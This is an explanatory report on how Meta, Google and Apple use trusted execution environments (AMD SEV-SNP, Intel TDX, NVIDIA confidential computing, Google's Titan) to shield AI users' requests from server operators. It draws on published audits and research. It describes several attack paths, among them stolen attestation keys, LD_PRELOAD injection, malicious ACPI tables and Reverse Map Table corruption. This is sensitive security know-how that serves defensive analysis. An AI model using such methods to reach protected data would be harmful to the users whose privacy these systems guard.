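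Meta's white paper lists these "authorized host identities" among the items researchers can audit, but its description of the phone's checks doesn't clearly include rejecting a chip that isn't in the log. In 2025 Meta told the reviewers that a future design would add cryptographic proof of which hosts belong to it. Whether the phone rejects unlogged chips matters because, in NCC Group's review, Bakos Lang and colleagues considered physical attacks on the chips improbable on the assumption that a check of device identities limits the service to hardware Meta owns.

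### Four ways around a valid attestation

Six Trail of Bits consultants spent a total of 12 engineer-weeks reviewing Private Processing, with access to source code and working machines. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Meta resolved 16, partially resolved four and left eight open. The reviewers rated all eight open issues low-severity or informational. The final report is dated August 2025 and became public in 2026.

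Meta fixed the four high-severity findings that directly concern the root of trust. Each would have let an attacker read messages while the phone still received a valid attestation.

The phone originally had no way to tell whether an attestation was fresh. A CVM could use the same report and TLS key for any number of connections, so an attacker who stole the key once could impersonate the server from then on. Hess and colleagues describe how engineers without access to the production servers could have carried out this attack. They would buy an AMD processor, run Meta's genuine CVM image on it, and extract the TLS key with a hardware attack. They would then install an ordinary computer inside Meta's network that uses the stolen key and report to impersonate the server to phones, and copies the messages as they pass through.

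This made physical attacks much more practical. Many of them are slow, unreliable or conspicuous, which is a serious obstacle in a busy data centre but not in a private laboratory where the attacker has to succeed only once. Meta fixed this by putting the phone's random number into each report, and the phone now rejects any report without it. An attacker who has only a stolen TLS key can no longer reuse it. However, someone who has extracted the chip's VCEK can still sign a new report with the right number, so the unfinished allowlist is still important.

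The phone also checked the firmware's patch level only in the attestation report, where the firmware itself writes it. AMD writes the patch level into the VCEK's certificate too, but the phone didn't compare the two. An attacker could therefore take a chip with old firmware, use a known flaw to load malicious code into its Secure Processor, and have that code report the latest version. The report would still have been signed with the old version's key, whose certificate gives the old patch level, so comparing them would have exposed the mismatch.

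Meta changed the check so that the versions in the report have to match those in the certificate. The app then enforces its minimum against values that compromised firmware can't forge. Bakos Lang and colleagues independently found the same mistake. Hess and colleagues warn that the fix has a limit, because the keys for future patch levels may also leak if an attacker takes over the Secure Processor's bootloader, which runs before its firmware.

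A third flaw let the host change a CVM's behaviour after the hardware had measured it. Each CVM got its machine-specific settings from a disk image that the host supplied and the launch digest didn't cover. One file on this disk set environment variables, which are named values that Linux programs read when they start. One such variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes a program load chosen code before anything else.

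An engineer with access to the host could therefore have put malicious code on the disk, disguised as one of the transparency proofs the CVM expected there, and set the variable to load it. The code would have run with full privileges and could have leaked users' messages through the logs. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables, whose values can have at most 50 characters and only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes.

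The darwin-init flaw in Apple's nodes also relied on an unmeasured configuration file, but Apple's trust caches still blocked new programs. The flaw in Meta's CVM was considerably worse because nothing stopped the attacker from running their own code.

The last of the four involved ACPI tables, which tell an operating system what hardware it is running on. They can also contain small programs that the operating system runs while setting up each device, and those programs can read and write memory. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies the tables. Meta's CVMs accepted the tables without measuring them, so a malicious host could define a fake device whose setup program altered the CVM's memory from inside the CVM, where AMD's encryption offers no protection.

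Hess and colleagues tested this by writing a table for an invented device and passing it to the CVM with a standard hypervisor option. They found their chosen value at the memory address they had picked, and the launch digest didn't change. Meta responded by switching to a bootloader based on Stage0, from Google's open-source Project Oak. The launch digest now includes the expected hash of the ACPI table, and the bootloader checks the table the host provides against that hash.

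None of these attacks depended on a flaw in AMD's attestation design, although some first required a compromised chip or key. They worked because the phone failed to check available evidence or the CVM trusted input that the hardware hadn't measured. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, Trail of Bits describes the problems as gaps in implementation and deployment, and expects other TEE-based services to repeat them. It adds that Meta could have caught many of them by testing what happens when a component misbehaves or receives malicious input.

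### How much outsiders can inspect

The remaining two high-severity findings were about the software behind the measurements. One was that phones didn't enforce which category of log entry a proof belonged to, so Meta gave them a list of categories to accept. The other was that the CVM images, like Apple's software, weren't reproducible from source code. Engineers compiled the bootloader by hand and kept it in an internal storage folder, and the reviewers thought a single engineer could have added malicious code without anyone ever discovering it.

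Meta has since automated its builds and keeps records of where each component comes from, but the images were still not fully reproducible at the end of the review. Meta lets eligible researchers inspect the compiled software but keeps private the models and system prompts, which it says contain no executable code.

Cloudflare's log is a list of separately signed entries. Many other transparency logs link their entries cryptographically, so that changing an old entry affects every later one. Hess and colleagues point out that Cloudflare could show two researchers different versions of an old entry, and the researchers would notice only by comparing every entry. They rated the issue informational because it would require Cloudflare to collude with Meta, which was outside the scope of their review. Meta left it unresolved, and its white paper confirms that the log still works this way.

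### Why the guarantees depend mainly on AMD and NVIDIA

NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its own review in the first half of 2025 and reported 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16. One of the more serious findings was that a phone would have indefinitely accepted an old CVM image with known vulnerabilities. Proofs now have an expiry date, and Meta can also revoke an image.

Bakos Lang and colleagues viewed Meta's work positively overall and placed it at the leading edge of what is possible. But they concluded that the system's enforceable guarantees rest primarily on SEV-SNP and NVIDIA Confidential Computing, which they described as fairly recent technologies with imperfect track records. Meta cannot design a system that fully compensates for an unknown flaw in a vendor's hardware or firmware.

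NCC Group's review left out AMD's and NVIDIA's services and their handling of keys. Trail of Bits left out the chipmakers' firmware and drivers and didn't attempt any physical attacks. The two reviews are good evidence about how Meta uses the chips, but they don't show whether the chips themselves can withstand a determined attacker.

There are few ways to exclude a chip that fails. AMD can revoke its intermediate key but, according to Bakos Lang and colleagues, has no way to revoke a single chip's certificate. Meta can require newer firmware if AMD has released a fix. Meta says it will consider disabling Private Processing and the features that depend on it if a flaw weakens its guarantees and no fix is in sight.

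## How does Google protect data on its TPUs, and which part rests on AMD?

Private AI Compute runs its language model inside enclaves on Google's TPUs (Tensor Processing Units), the chips Google designs for AI. The servers that receive a request, route it and filter the answer are confidential virtual machines on AMD processors. They use the same SEV-SNP technology as Meta's, though Meta relies on AMD for a different share of the work. People often describe the whole service as running inside TPU enclaves, which overlooks the AMD servers.

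In its technical brief of November 2025, Google calls both its AMD and TPU machines "trusted nodes". It says the AMD machines have a hardware TEE, while the models run on a "hardened TPU platform" with privacy and security properties "comparable to a typical TEE". Google also calls this platform Titanium Intelligence Enclave, a name that suggests something closer to a standard TEE than that wording supports.

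The AMD servers handle users' text in readable form, so an attacker who defeated SEV-SNP on one of them could read requests on their way to a TPU and answers on their way back, however well Google had protected the TPU itself.

### A request's path through Google's servers

A request from a phone passes through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, then reaches the front-end server, which sends it to an orchestration pipeline. The pipeline picks a TPU server, and the Gemini model there writes a response. The response goes back through the pipeline to a set of safety modules, which check it against Google's policies and look for copyrighted material. The front end, the pipeline and the safety modules all run on AMD processors.

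The phone and the front end communicate through Oak Session, an open-source protocol from Project Oak that combines encryption with attestation. The servers behind the front end use Application Layer Transport Security (ALTS), which is roughly Google's internal version of TLS.

Google says the phone and the front end attest to each other. The front end checks the state of the phone and the integrity of the app. The phone's check of the front end is less direct than in Apple's and Meta's services. NCC Group, which also assessed Meta's service, announced its review of Google's in its *Public Report* (2025), and its full assessment for Google explains the procedure.

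The phone's software has the public key of the front end's long-lived key pair built in. The private key is in Keystore, an internal Google service that uses keys on behalf of other programs. To use Keystore, the front end needs a signed token from Borg Prime, the service that orchestrates every task on Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token only after checking the front end's attestation, which shows that the right software is running inside a genuine AMD enclave. Keystore checks the token and then performs the decryption the front end needs.

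The phone therefore recognises a genuine front end by whether it can use a particular key. Google's brief describes the last step a little differently, saying that Google provisions a secret key to servers that pass. In both accounts, the phone relies on Google to make that key available only to the right machines.

The servers behind the front end follow a similar procedure without Keystore. Each AMD server creates a key pair when it starts, and Borg Prime signs a token for the public key after checking the server's attestation. When two servers connect, each verifies the other's token. The tokens expire, so Google also needs a protected time service to stop an attacker from setting a server's clock back and reusing an expired token.

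Apple and Meta also let one server check another on the phone's behalf, but the phone has already verified the measured software of the server doing the checking. Borg Prime is part of Google's general infrastructure, and nothing in NCC Group's description suggests that phones can verify it. The description also doesn't mention the phone asking for proof that the server's software is in a public log, which Apple's and Meta's phone software requires.

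### How Titan vouches for a TPU server

On the TPU servers, the chain of trust starts with Titan, Google's security chip. Titan sits on the motherboard between the flash memory that stores the startup firmware and the components that load it, including the main processor. By default, Google's production machines check the digital signature on every boot component, and a machine that fails the check can't join the production network, according to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*. Titan can also revoke firmware, so an attacker can't reinstall an old version with known flaws.

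Titan also gives each machine an identity. At the factory, Google installs keys bound to the Titan chip, which the server later uses to attest its software, from the first code that anyone could change up to the operating system. A Google authentication service compares the result with reference values that Google keeps internally, and the server gets the credentials it needs for encrypted connections only if they match.

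Google checks the application programs separately with Binary Authorization for Borg, which lets only signed and authorised code with approved configurations run. It schedules Private AI Compute's programs only on machines that have the intended software underneath.

Google describes the Titan attestation as "internal-facing". The phone receives none of it and has to rely on Google's conclusion that the TPU server is sound. The practical reason is that the pipeline chooses a TPU server only after the phone has sent its request. Even if the phone received the evidence, the check wouldn't be independent, because Google designed Titan, installed its keys and decides which measurements are acceptable, whereas AMD's attestation is at least signed by another company.

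Google Cloud notes that the wiring between a security chip on the motherboard and the processor is relatively slow, and that someone with access to the machine can tamper with that wiring to get around the chip's checks. Google therefore puts another root of trust inside the processors. In a 2024 description, Google Cloud identifies it as Caliptra, an open-source design that measures a chip's firmware and signs the result with a key held in that chip. Because Caliptra is built into the processor's silicon, an attacker can't get between the two by altering the circuit board.

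Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, has an "integrated root-of-trust", according to slides that Google (2025) presented at Hot Chips, a conference on processor design. But the Private AI Compute brief says only that attestation uses a root of trust "based on Titan". It isn't clear whether a TPU signs anything about itself in this service, or whether Google infers that the TPU is sound from the checks on the server around it.

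### What protects the data while the model runs

Google extended its security hardware to TPUs with the sixth generation, Trillium, to meet the needs of Private AI Compute. The measures it has described mostly remove ways to access the machine.

Nobody, including administrators, can open a shell on a TPU server to run commands. Google says this applies even in "break glass" emergencies, when companies normally let engineers bypass the usual controls. NCC Group saw two sets of rules for administrative commands. The broader set applies while Google is preparing or repairing a server, and a stricter set replaces it when Private AI Compute is running. According to Google, engineers can use the broader rules only after a fresh installation, so there should be no user data left to read. NCC Group found the rules appropriate but didn't analyse how Google enforces them.

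Google's approach to protecting data on its TPUs is closer to Apple's than to AMD's. Google's description of the TPU platform emphasizes allowing only approved software onto the machine and giving administrators no way to change it. If that is how the platform works, a serious flaw in the TPU server's system software could expose the data, as it could on an Apple node.

An attacker could also copy data through a malicious device attached to the server. Devices such as TPUs and network cards have direct memory access, which means they can read and write the server's main memory without going through the processor. Google uses an input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) to limit each device to the memory assigned to it. Its custom motherboards also leave out debugging ports and can signal when someone tampers with a connector. Google relies on the physical security of its data centres to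 protect against other hardware attacks.

Much less is public about memory encryption on TPU servers. Google says in its brief that it uses memory encryption to harden its systems against physical theft of data. The AMD servers' memory is encrypted by design, but Google doesn't specify in the brief whether it also encrypts a TPU server's main memory or the high-bandwidth memory on each TPU (192 GiB on an Ironwood chip).

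Google also doesn't say in the brief whether it encrypts the direct links between TPUs, although ALTS encrypts traffic between servers. Large models depend on these links because they run on many chips at once, and Google can join up to 9,216 Ironwood chips. Google Cloud's stated principle is to treat the chip package as the boundary and distrust every cable and connector outside it. If Google follows this principle for TPUs, it must encrypt the links between them.

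The H100s in Meta's service have both of these gaps, so Google's TPUs aren't necessarily worse. But Meta discloses the gaps, so outsiders can judge the risk and ask what Meta does about it, which they can't yet do for Google's TPUs.

### What NCC Group reviewed

Ten NCC Group consultants, working remotely, spent 100 person-days on Private AI Compute between spring and autumn 2025. An architecture review took 21 days. The consultants then spent 20 days on the Oak Session library and the attestation and encryption between servers, and 44 on the front end's source code, the relay, the transparency log and the rules for outgoing data. They spent the remaining 15 days on the public report.

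The reviewers worked mainly from Google's documents and source code, and they interviewed its engineers. They covered the TPU platform only in the architecture review. The AMD platform, the phone apps and the code that implements ALTS were out of scope. The review is therefore useful evidence about the overall design and some of the software, but it provides little evidence about whether either hardware platform is sound.

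NCC Group reported 11 findings and rated none above medium risk. Two of the three medium-risk findings were about the Oak Session library, which set no limit on the messages it would queue or the attestation data it would accept. An attacker could have used this to exhaust a program's memory, which would disrupt the service but not reveal anyone's data. Google said it was working on the findings in the table, but it hadn't finished fixing any of them when the report came out.

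A low-risk finding in the same library is more relevant to the root of trust. When two machines set up a secure session, they exchange several messages containing keys and attestation evidence. In a secure protocol, both sides check that their records of the whole exchange match, so that an attacker can't alter a message unnoticed. Oak Session didn't do this for the full exchange. NCC Group warned that this might allow various attacks but couldn't determine whether any would work in practice.

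NCC Group also noticed a problem in the function that is supposed to confirm that an encrypted session belongs to the machine that passed attestation. If no attestation had succeeded, the function had nothing to compare and reported success. NCC Group didn't count this as a vulnerability, because other code should prevent the situation, but it recommended that the function fail instead. The recommendation seems right, since several flaws in Meta's service let software accept a server without enforcing all the available evidence.

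The consultants described the front end as a small, well-written service. Their only security finding in its own code was a weakness in how it verifies the certificates that Android phones present.

Some of the other checks depended heavily on Google's word. When a program crashes, the system can save a copy of its memory for engineers to study, which might include someone's messages. Google has switched this off for the three programs that it says handle raw user data. NCC Group's consultants didn't have permission to test this themselves, so Google's engineers crashed each program during a screen-sharing session and showed that no copy appeared. The consultants couldn't verify that only those three programs handle user data.

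Engineers could still see the error messages a crashed program had printed. Google says its software removes everything from these messages except fixed text written by the programmers. It acknowledges the filter could have bugs and says it has automated tests to catch them.

The consultants also reviewed the list of more than 370 internal services that Private AI Compute's programs were allowed to contact, looking for any that might receive private data. They found few obvious problems but had time for only a light check of each service. The list mainly prevents accidents, because a malicious program could ignore it.

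The remaining medium-risk finding was about timing. A phone must get an anonymous token before it sends a request. An insider who could see when phones ask for tokens and when requests arrive might match the two, especially when few people are using the service. NCC Group considered timing attacks the most prominent risk to users' privacy because they are hard to detect and a single insider could in principle carry one out. Google responded that the number of users creates enough noise to make this difficult.

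### How far the system protects users from Google

NCC Group concluded that the design gives users a high level of protection against malicious insiders. A rogue administrator shouldn't be able to read private data even with control of the hypervisor on any number of servers. Data could leak only if Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware were compromised, and Google manages each under procedures meant to stop any one employee from compromising it.

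Google as a whole could still read the data. It could modify the front end to copy every request to another system, then have Borg Prime issue a fraudulent token for the modified version. Because the modified server could use the expected key, the phone would send its request. Only the relay would still offer some protection, by making it hard to single out a particular person.

NCC Group considers this power unavoidable because whoever designs the chip that runs the model can always build in a way to leak the data. Splitting the work among several companies so that none sees the whole request would remove the need to trust the chip's designer, but this method, like homomorphic encryption, is far too slow for a large language model.

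This argument is convincing for the TPU but less so for Borg Prime. Apple could also build a leak into its chips, but it can't change the software on its nodes without a public log entry. A fraudulent token from Borg Prime might leave no trace that outsiders could find. Users have to trust Google as the maker of the hardware, but Google could still make its software decisions easier to check.

At launch, Google had taken only the first steps toward letting outsiders check the service. It published the hashes of its application programs, which don't show what the programs do, and Pixel owners could see in their phones' network logs when the service was in use. NCC Group found that only Google and auditors with access to its internal systems could check whether anyone had compromised the service's components.

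Even those auditors would have had difficulty, because Google's instructions didn't explain how to confirm that the keys used to approve a program were the right ones. A program approved with a malicious key would have passed. It also wasn't clear whether the log covered every configuration package that contained security settings. This gap is worth closing because the flaws in Apple's darwin-init and Meta's environment variables both came from unmeasured configuration.

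Google said that future releases would let experts inspect the attestation evidence from phones and servers and confirm that it includes only approved programs. It also promised more audits, more ways to inspect its code, and an expanded bug bounty programme to cover Private AI Compute. It gave no dates, and it is unclear which of these steps it had taken by late 2026.

Access to the attestation evidence would make the most difference, because that evidence could reveal a modified front end. NCC Group expects it would probably even expose a case where a court ordered Google and a relay company to jointly identify a user.

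### TPU 8tx extends AMD's protection to the accelerator

On 9 November 2026, Google announced TPU 8tx, a system that joins the two halves of this design more closely. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) presents it as one of two additions to the eighth generation of TPUs. In a statement reprinted in *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026), AMD calls it the first cloud TPU system with "hardware-enforced confidential computing".

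According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, TPU 8tx uses the same silicon as the TPU 8t, which Google introduced in April 2026. The main change for security is the host, the ordinary processor that prepares data and sends it to the accelerators. TPU 8tx replaces the Google Axion hosts of the TPU 8t with AMD's fifth-generation EPYC processors, known as Turin.

A confidential virtual machine normally keeps attached devices out of its protected memory. An accelerator needs fast access to that memory, but a fake or misconfigured one could copy everything in it. According to AMD, as reported by TechRadar, SEV works with the TPU to extend the protected environment to the accelerators. The system checks each accelerator's identity and security configuration before granting it direct access to protected memory. Meta has to do the equivalent check on its GPUs in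 its own software.

AMD says that prompts, model weights and intermediate data stay encrypted in the host's memory and in transit. AMD promises "hardware isolation" while the TPU is computing, which doesn't necessarily mean that the TPU's memory is encrypted. TechRadar notes that key security details are still unpublished. The most useful would be whether TPU memory and the links between TPUs are encrypted, who certifies a TPU's identity, and whether customers can verify the certificate themselves.

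Google hasn't said directly why it chose AMD over its own processor. TechRadar suggests that Google's existing confidential computing services, which run on AMD and Intel chips, have already been tested for years. AMD says that Google's security experts have reviewed the firmware of AMD's security processor in depth. This counts in AMD's favour, though the account comes from AMD itself and Google is its customer.

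Google plans to let selected customers install TPU 8tx in their own data centres, which Google wouldn't control. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI and computing infrastructure at Google Cloud, has argued that the technology reduces the risk of machine operators reaching sensitive data, even in other companies' facilities. SEV is harder to rely on there, because AMD assumes that whoever houses a machine won't tap its memory bus.

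Private AI Compute isn't known to use TPU 8tx. AMD's statement, as Gibson reprints it, doesn't mention the service. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, describes TPU 8tx as a system for regulated businesses and governments and lists it as "Coming soon". Private AI Compute launched a year earlier on the hardened platform, and Google's claim that TPU 8tx is a first suggests that the older platform lacks this kind of protection. This is uncertain because the claim includes the word "cloud", so Google may be comparing TPU 8tx only with the TPUs it rents to customers.

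If Google moved Private AI Compute to TPU 8tx, a signature from outside Google could help verify the servers that run the model, and the phone might eventually be able to check that signature. But the model servers would then depend on AMD's SEV too, so a flaw in it could affect every stage of a request.

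## What protects Apple's requests when they run on Google, Intel and NVIDIA hardware?

On 8 June 2026, at its annual developer conference, Apple announced that some Private Cloud Compute (PCC) requests would run in Google's data centres. Those machines combine Intel processors, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan chip, none of which Apple designed. They run the largest of the new models that Apple and Google built together from the technology behind Gemini. Apple's own servers stay in use, and InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* describes the change as an expansion rather than a migration.

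The move puts Apple's protected software on a host that Google owns, a problem that Apple's own nodes don't have. Google also employs the people who can open the machines. Apple says its requirements haven't changed. A server must keep nothing after it answers a request, nobody may have privileged access while it runs, attackers must not be able to single out a user, and outsiders must be able to check all this. Apple also keeps control of the PCC software, and its devices accept only software that Apple has cryptographically approved.

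Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) describe Google's side of the arrangement in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*. Intel's TDX isolates the virtual machines, NVIDIA's Confidential Computing extends the protection to the GPU, as it does in Meta's service, and Titan attests to the boot process and the hardware platform. Apple didn't explain in its announcement why it uses NVIDIA's GPUs instead of Google's TPUs. One advantage of NVIDIA's GPUs is that a company other than Google certifies them.

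### How Intel TDX differs from SEV-SNP

TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) does much the same job as AMD's SEV-SNP. It encrypts each confidential virtual machine (CVM) with its own key, protects the processor's register contents when the host takes over, and provides an attestation.

AMD's trusted code is firmware that runs on a separate security processor. Intel's is the TDX Module, a program signed by Intel that runs on the main processor in a special mode closed to the hypervisor. The hypervisor has to call this module to create, start or shut down a CVM. Intel publishes the module's source code, but *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) points out that customers still have to trust that Intel compiled the signed version from that source.

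Intel also keeps changing the module. Intel (2026) issued one edition of its specification in May and another in November. A phone, or whoever checks on its behalf, therefore has to verify which version a server is running. According to Intel's *Infrastructure setup*, the signed report, which Intel calls a quote, lets a remote party confirm that a virtual machine is using TDX and that the components TDX depends on are at an expected level.

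A small program signs the quote and is protected by SGX (Software Guard Extensions), an older Intel technology that isolates single programs. A weakness in SGX can therefore undermine TDX attestation even if TDX itself is sound. Intel runs an online service that supplies the certificates and lists of revoked ones, whereas AMD has no way to revoke a single chip's certificate.

TDX can also record what loads after the starting image. Software inside the CVM can add the hash of each later item to runtime measurement registers. It can't erase an earlier hash, because the processor combines each new one with the value already there. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* confirms that its TDX machines fill in these registers. SEV-SNP's launch digest covers only the starting image, so Meta had to continue the chain of measurements in its own software.

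The two technologies also check memory differently. AMD's Reverse Map Table stops software from changing a CVM's pages but uses no cryptography. Cheng and colleagues report that an Intel processor detects tampering when it loads data back from memory. This is stronger in theory, but they add that TDX has no defence against someone who physically restores an old copy of the memory.

TDX has two further limits that matter for Apple. Its threat model excludes side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing or power use. The host also controls much of what a CVM receives from outside, including its clock, emulated devices and the ACPI tables that caused trouble in Meta's system. The software inside the CVM has to treat all of these as potentially hostile.

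### Publishing and locking down the host

Apple includes every component in the trusted computing base (TCB), from the firmware through the host and guest operating systems to the application, whereas confidential computing normally excludes the host. Apple applies its rules on public inspection and privileged access to all of these components.

Apple says it does this because it doesn't want to rely on confidential computing alone against attacks from outside the CVM, including side-channel attacks. To spy on a CVM from the host, an administrator usually has to run their own code there. If the host runs only approved software and gives administrators no access, they have to break into it before they can attack TDX. If someone does find a flaw in the host, TDX should still keep the CVM's memory unreadable. Meta, by contrast, leaves its hosts untrusted.

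Host software is large, and publishing it doesn't remove its flaws. Apple's darwin-init was also published and measured. The rule against privileged access doesn't stop someone from tapping the server's wiring, either.

The protection also depends on reliable evidence of what the host is running. According to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, described an environment in which both guest and host are fully attested. TDX attests the guest. The evidence about the host presumably comes at least partly from Titan, so Google's chip would be attesting to software on Google's machine.

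Patil and Lagar-Cavilla say that Apple and Google engineered an open-source host stack specifically so that outsiders could inspect it. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) repeated the description 12 days later. Neither post names a repository for the code. To tell whether Google was running that code, researchers would also need a way to match it to the measurements from a live server.

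### Attestation from two vendors

Apple tries to ensure that one stolen attestation key isn't enough to impersonate a server. For any component that an attacker could use to leak user data, Apple requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors to support the attestation of its software. Someone who stole a key from an Intel processor would still need a matching statement from another company's chip.

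The same rule is meant to limit the vendors' power. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026) summarises Krstić as arguing for multi-party control across vendors, so that users have to trust even the hardware supplier as little as possible.

InfoQ concludes that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone wouldn't be enough to break the chain of verification. Apple's own claim is narrower, covering only the attestation of software, and only for components that could leak data. A second signature doesn't help if the isolation fails. If an attacker uses a flaw in TDX to read a CVM's memory, both vendors' chips can correctly report that the approved software is running while the attacker copies the data.

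It is also unclear which vendors vouch for which component. Intel and Google are the obvious pair for the main processor. NVIDIA certifies the GPU, but neither Apple's announcement nor the published summaries of Krstić's talk identify a second root of trust for the GPU's firmware. Google's Titan chip is the most likely candidate, which would make Google one of the two vendors for both the processor and the GPU.

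Two reports are useful only if they describe the same machine. Otherwise an attacker could present an Intel report from one server and a Titan report from another as coming from a single healthy machine. Systems can prevent this by including a hash of one report in the other, or by having both chips sign the same fresh key. In the announcement, Apple doesn't describe its method or specify whether the phone checks both chains itself or leaves one to a server, as Apple's newer agent features already do for some nodes.

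### The ledger of Google's hardware

Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. It describes the ledger as a defence against supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with equipment or swaps it before it goes into service.

The ledger could also serve as the kind of allowlist that Hess and colleagues recommended to Meta. If an attacker used keys from a processor bought elsewhere to pose as a PCC server, the fake server wouldn't be in the ledger.

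How well the ledger protects requests depends on when someone checks it. If phones reject every unlisted machine, an impostor never receives a request, but if only auditors check, they may discover the impostor after it has read people's data. Apple calls the ledger cryptographically verifiable but doesn't specify in its announcement who can read it, what identifies a machine, or whether phones reject unlisted ones. InfoQ says the ledger tracks every physical component independently of Google's own attestation, which is more than Apple has claimed.

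Even a strictly enforced ledger covers only the hardware's identity. If someone tampers with a machine before Apple lists it, the machine still gets an entry like any other. Someone could also tamper with a machine already in service by adding an interposer, a circuit board between the processor and its memory that can observe or alter the traffic. The processor would keep the same identity and still match its entry. Apple therefore depends on inspections before a machine joins and on Google's guards afterwards.

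### Why the keys have their own virtual machine

An attacker who copied a server's private decryption key could read any request encrypted for that server. They could do so on another computer, where the server's software couldn't limit the damage.

Software that reads data from the network is the most likely to let an attacker in, because outsiders choose what it receives. A malformed request might exploit a programming error and give its sender control of the program. On Apple silicon, the key would still be inside the Secure Enclave. An Intel server has no Secure Enclave, so Apple keeps the attested keys in a separate CVM that it isolates from external input. An attacker who takes over the CVM that processes requests would still have to get past the isolation between the two CVMs to steal the keys.

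This is a sensible use of TDX, but it gives less protection than a separate security processor. If the key CVM shares a processor with the others, a serious flaw in TDX could expose it along with them. An attacker inside the request-handling CVM could read the requests being processed there, and might also be able to make the key CVM decrypt more requests for as long as the break-in lasted, even without obtaining the key.

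Apple contains such a break-in in two other ways. A dedicated process does the first parsing of each request's network data in its own namespace, a restricted view of the system that hides other processes and files. Apple also restarts the shared inference software after a short time. Many users' requests pass through that software, so an attacker who controlled it could otherwise stay and collect them.

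### What has appeared since June

Krstić gave the fullest public explanation so far at the Confidential Computing Summit in San Francisco on 23 and 24 June 2026. He presented a four-level scale for judging private AI services. At Level 0, users rely on the operator's policies. Level 1 adds a sealed environment that auditors can check, with a measured boot and tamper-resistant logs. Level 2 adds public verification, anonymous access and protection against targeting. At Level 3, which Apple calls "Frontier Security and Privacy", the service must also resist sophisticated side-channel attacks and compromised hardware from the supply chain.

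According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, Krstić argued that most systems in use today reach Level 1 at best. The scale is useful because it separates protections that companies often advertise together. But it isn't a neutral ranking, because Apple wrote it and the requirements for Level 3 closely match the additions Apple had announced two weeks earlier.

Apple promised to add technical details to its PCC Security Guide "later this year". The guide changed on 7 July, when ConductAtlas captured an expanded list of topics, but no chapter title includes Google Cloud, Intel or NVIDIA. The chapter on the hardware root of trust is still about custom-built server hardware. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) also lists a minor update on 14 August and, as of 8 October, nothing after it. The record shows no sign of the promised details, though Apple may have published them since then.

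Apple's research environment for its own servers runs on a Mac, which can't reproduce a server built from Intel, NVIDIA and Google chips. Apple has therefore promised researchers public tools, copies of all the compiled software and, through its bounty programme, access to live PCC nodes in a research mode. Live access would be one advantage over what researchers have for Apple silicon, where Sentry's published attack was tried only in simulation. Apple planned to release the research programme's details with the new guide, and it isn't clear whether anyone outside the companies has used a live node yet.

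Independent audits haven't filled the gap either. The latest audit report from Apple (2026), by Ernst & Young, covers the system that prepares PCC servers for service. The audit period ended on 30 April 2026, more than five weeks before Apple announced the expansion.

In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a question on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked how anyone could tell where a particular request had run, and whether companies could keep their data in one region. Nobody had replied by 13 June. In July, MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026) reported that Apple was adding a prompt that asks for permission before data goes to Google Cloud. The prompt gives users a choice, but it doesn't show which machine handled the request.

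InfoQ reports that the companies haven't disclosed which Google Cloud regions are involved or how much capacity Apple has reserved. The region matters partly because it affects which governments can make demands of Google. Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asked what would happen if a government gave Google an order that Apple would have fought in court. If the design works, Google has no readable requests to hand over. A government could still order Google to change the host's software or give someone physical access to the servers. Attestation should expose the software change but might not detect the physical access.

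The biggest uncertainty is how much of the design is running. Apple said in June that the Google Cloud servers would gradually move towards the complete set of protections during a summer preview. It didn't say which protections were missing at the start, and it isn't clear whether the process has finished. NVIDIA said at the launch that its technology means nobody, including the people who built the system, can look at users' data. That claim was premature because, by Apple's own account, the service's protections were incomplete.

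## Which attacks let a server's administrator defeat commodity TEEs through software?

Meta's service, the AMD servers in Google's service and the part of Apple's service that runs on Google Cloud all rely on a commodity TEE to keep users' text from the host's administrators. Researchers have broken that protection several times using only software. Most of the published attacks are on AMD's SEV-SNP, so they mainly concern Meta and Google. They don't apply to Apple's own servers, which use neither SEV-SNP nor TDX.

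In each case, the attacker controls the hypervisor, as a rogue administrator would. Some attacks also require control of the UEFI, the motherboard's startup firmware, which AMD's threat model treats as untrusted. Three generations of AMD's EPYC server processors support SEV-SNP: Milan (Zen 3), Genoa (Zen 4) and Turin (Zen 5).

### Corrupting the record of who owns each page

The Reverse Map Table is supposed to stop the host from changing a CVM's memory. CacheWarp, presented in 2024, got around this protection without altering the table. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) reports that the attack used a faulty processor instruction to return parts of a CVM to an earlier state. AMD issued an update to fix the fault.

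Later attacks corrupt the table itself, which sits in main memory. Some of its entries protect the table's own pages from the host, but the host can still write to the table until the Secure Processor has written those entries. In *RMPocalypse* (2025), Benedict Schlüter and Shweta Shinde of ETH Zurich exploited this gap on all three generations. Corrupting a single entry undid the rest of SEV-SNP's protection, which let them forge attestations, switch on a CVM's debug mode, inject code and restore old register contents. The Hacker News (2025) reported a success rate of 100%. AMD reproduced the problem and attributed it to a race condition during setup, according to a notice from the server maker MiTAC Computing (2025).

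In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) found another way to corrupt the table during setup. The parts of an AMD processor exchange data over an internal network, whose routing rules determine whether a request goes to main memory or to a device. The Secure Processor sets and locks the rules for main memory. The UEFI sets the rules for devices and is then supposed to have the Secure Processor lock those too.

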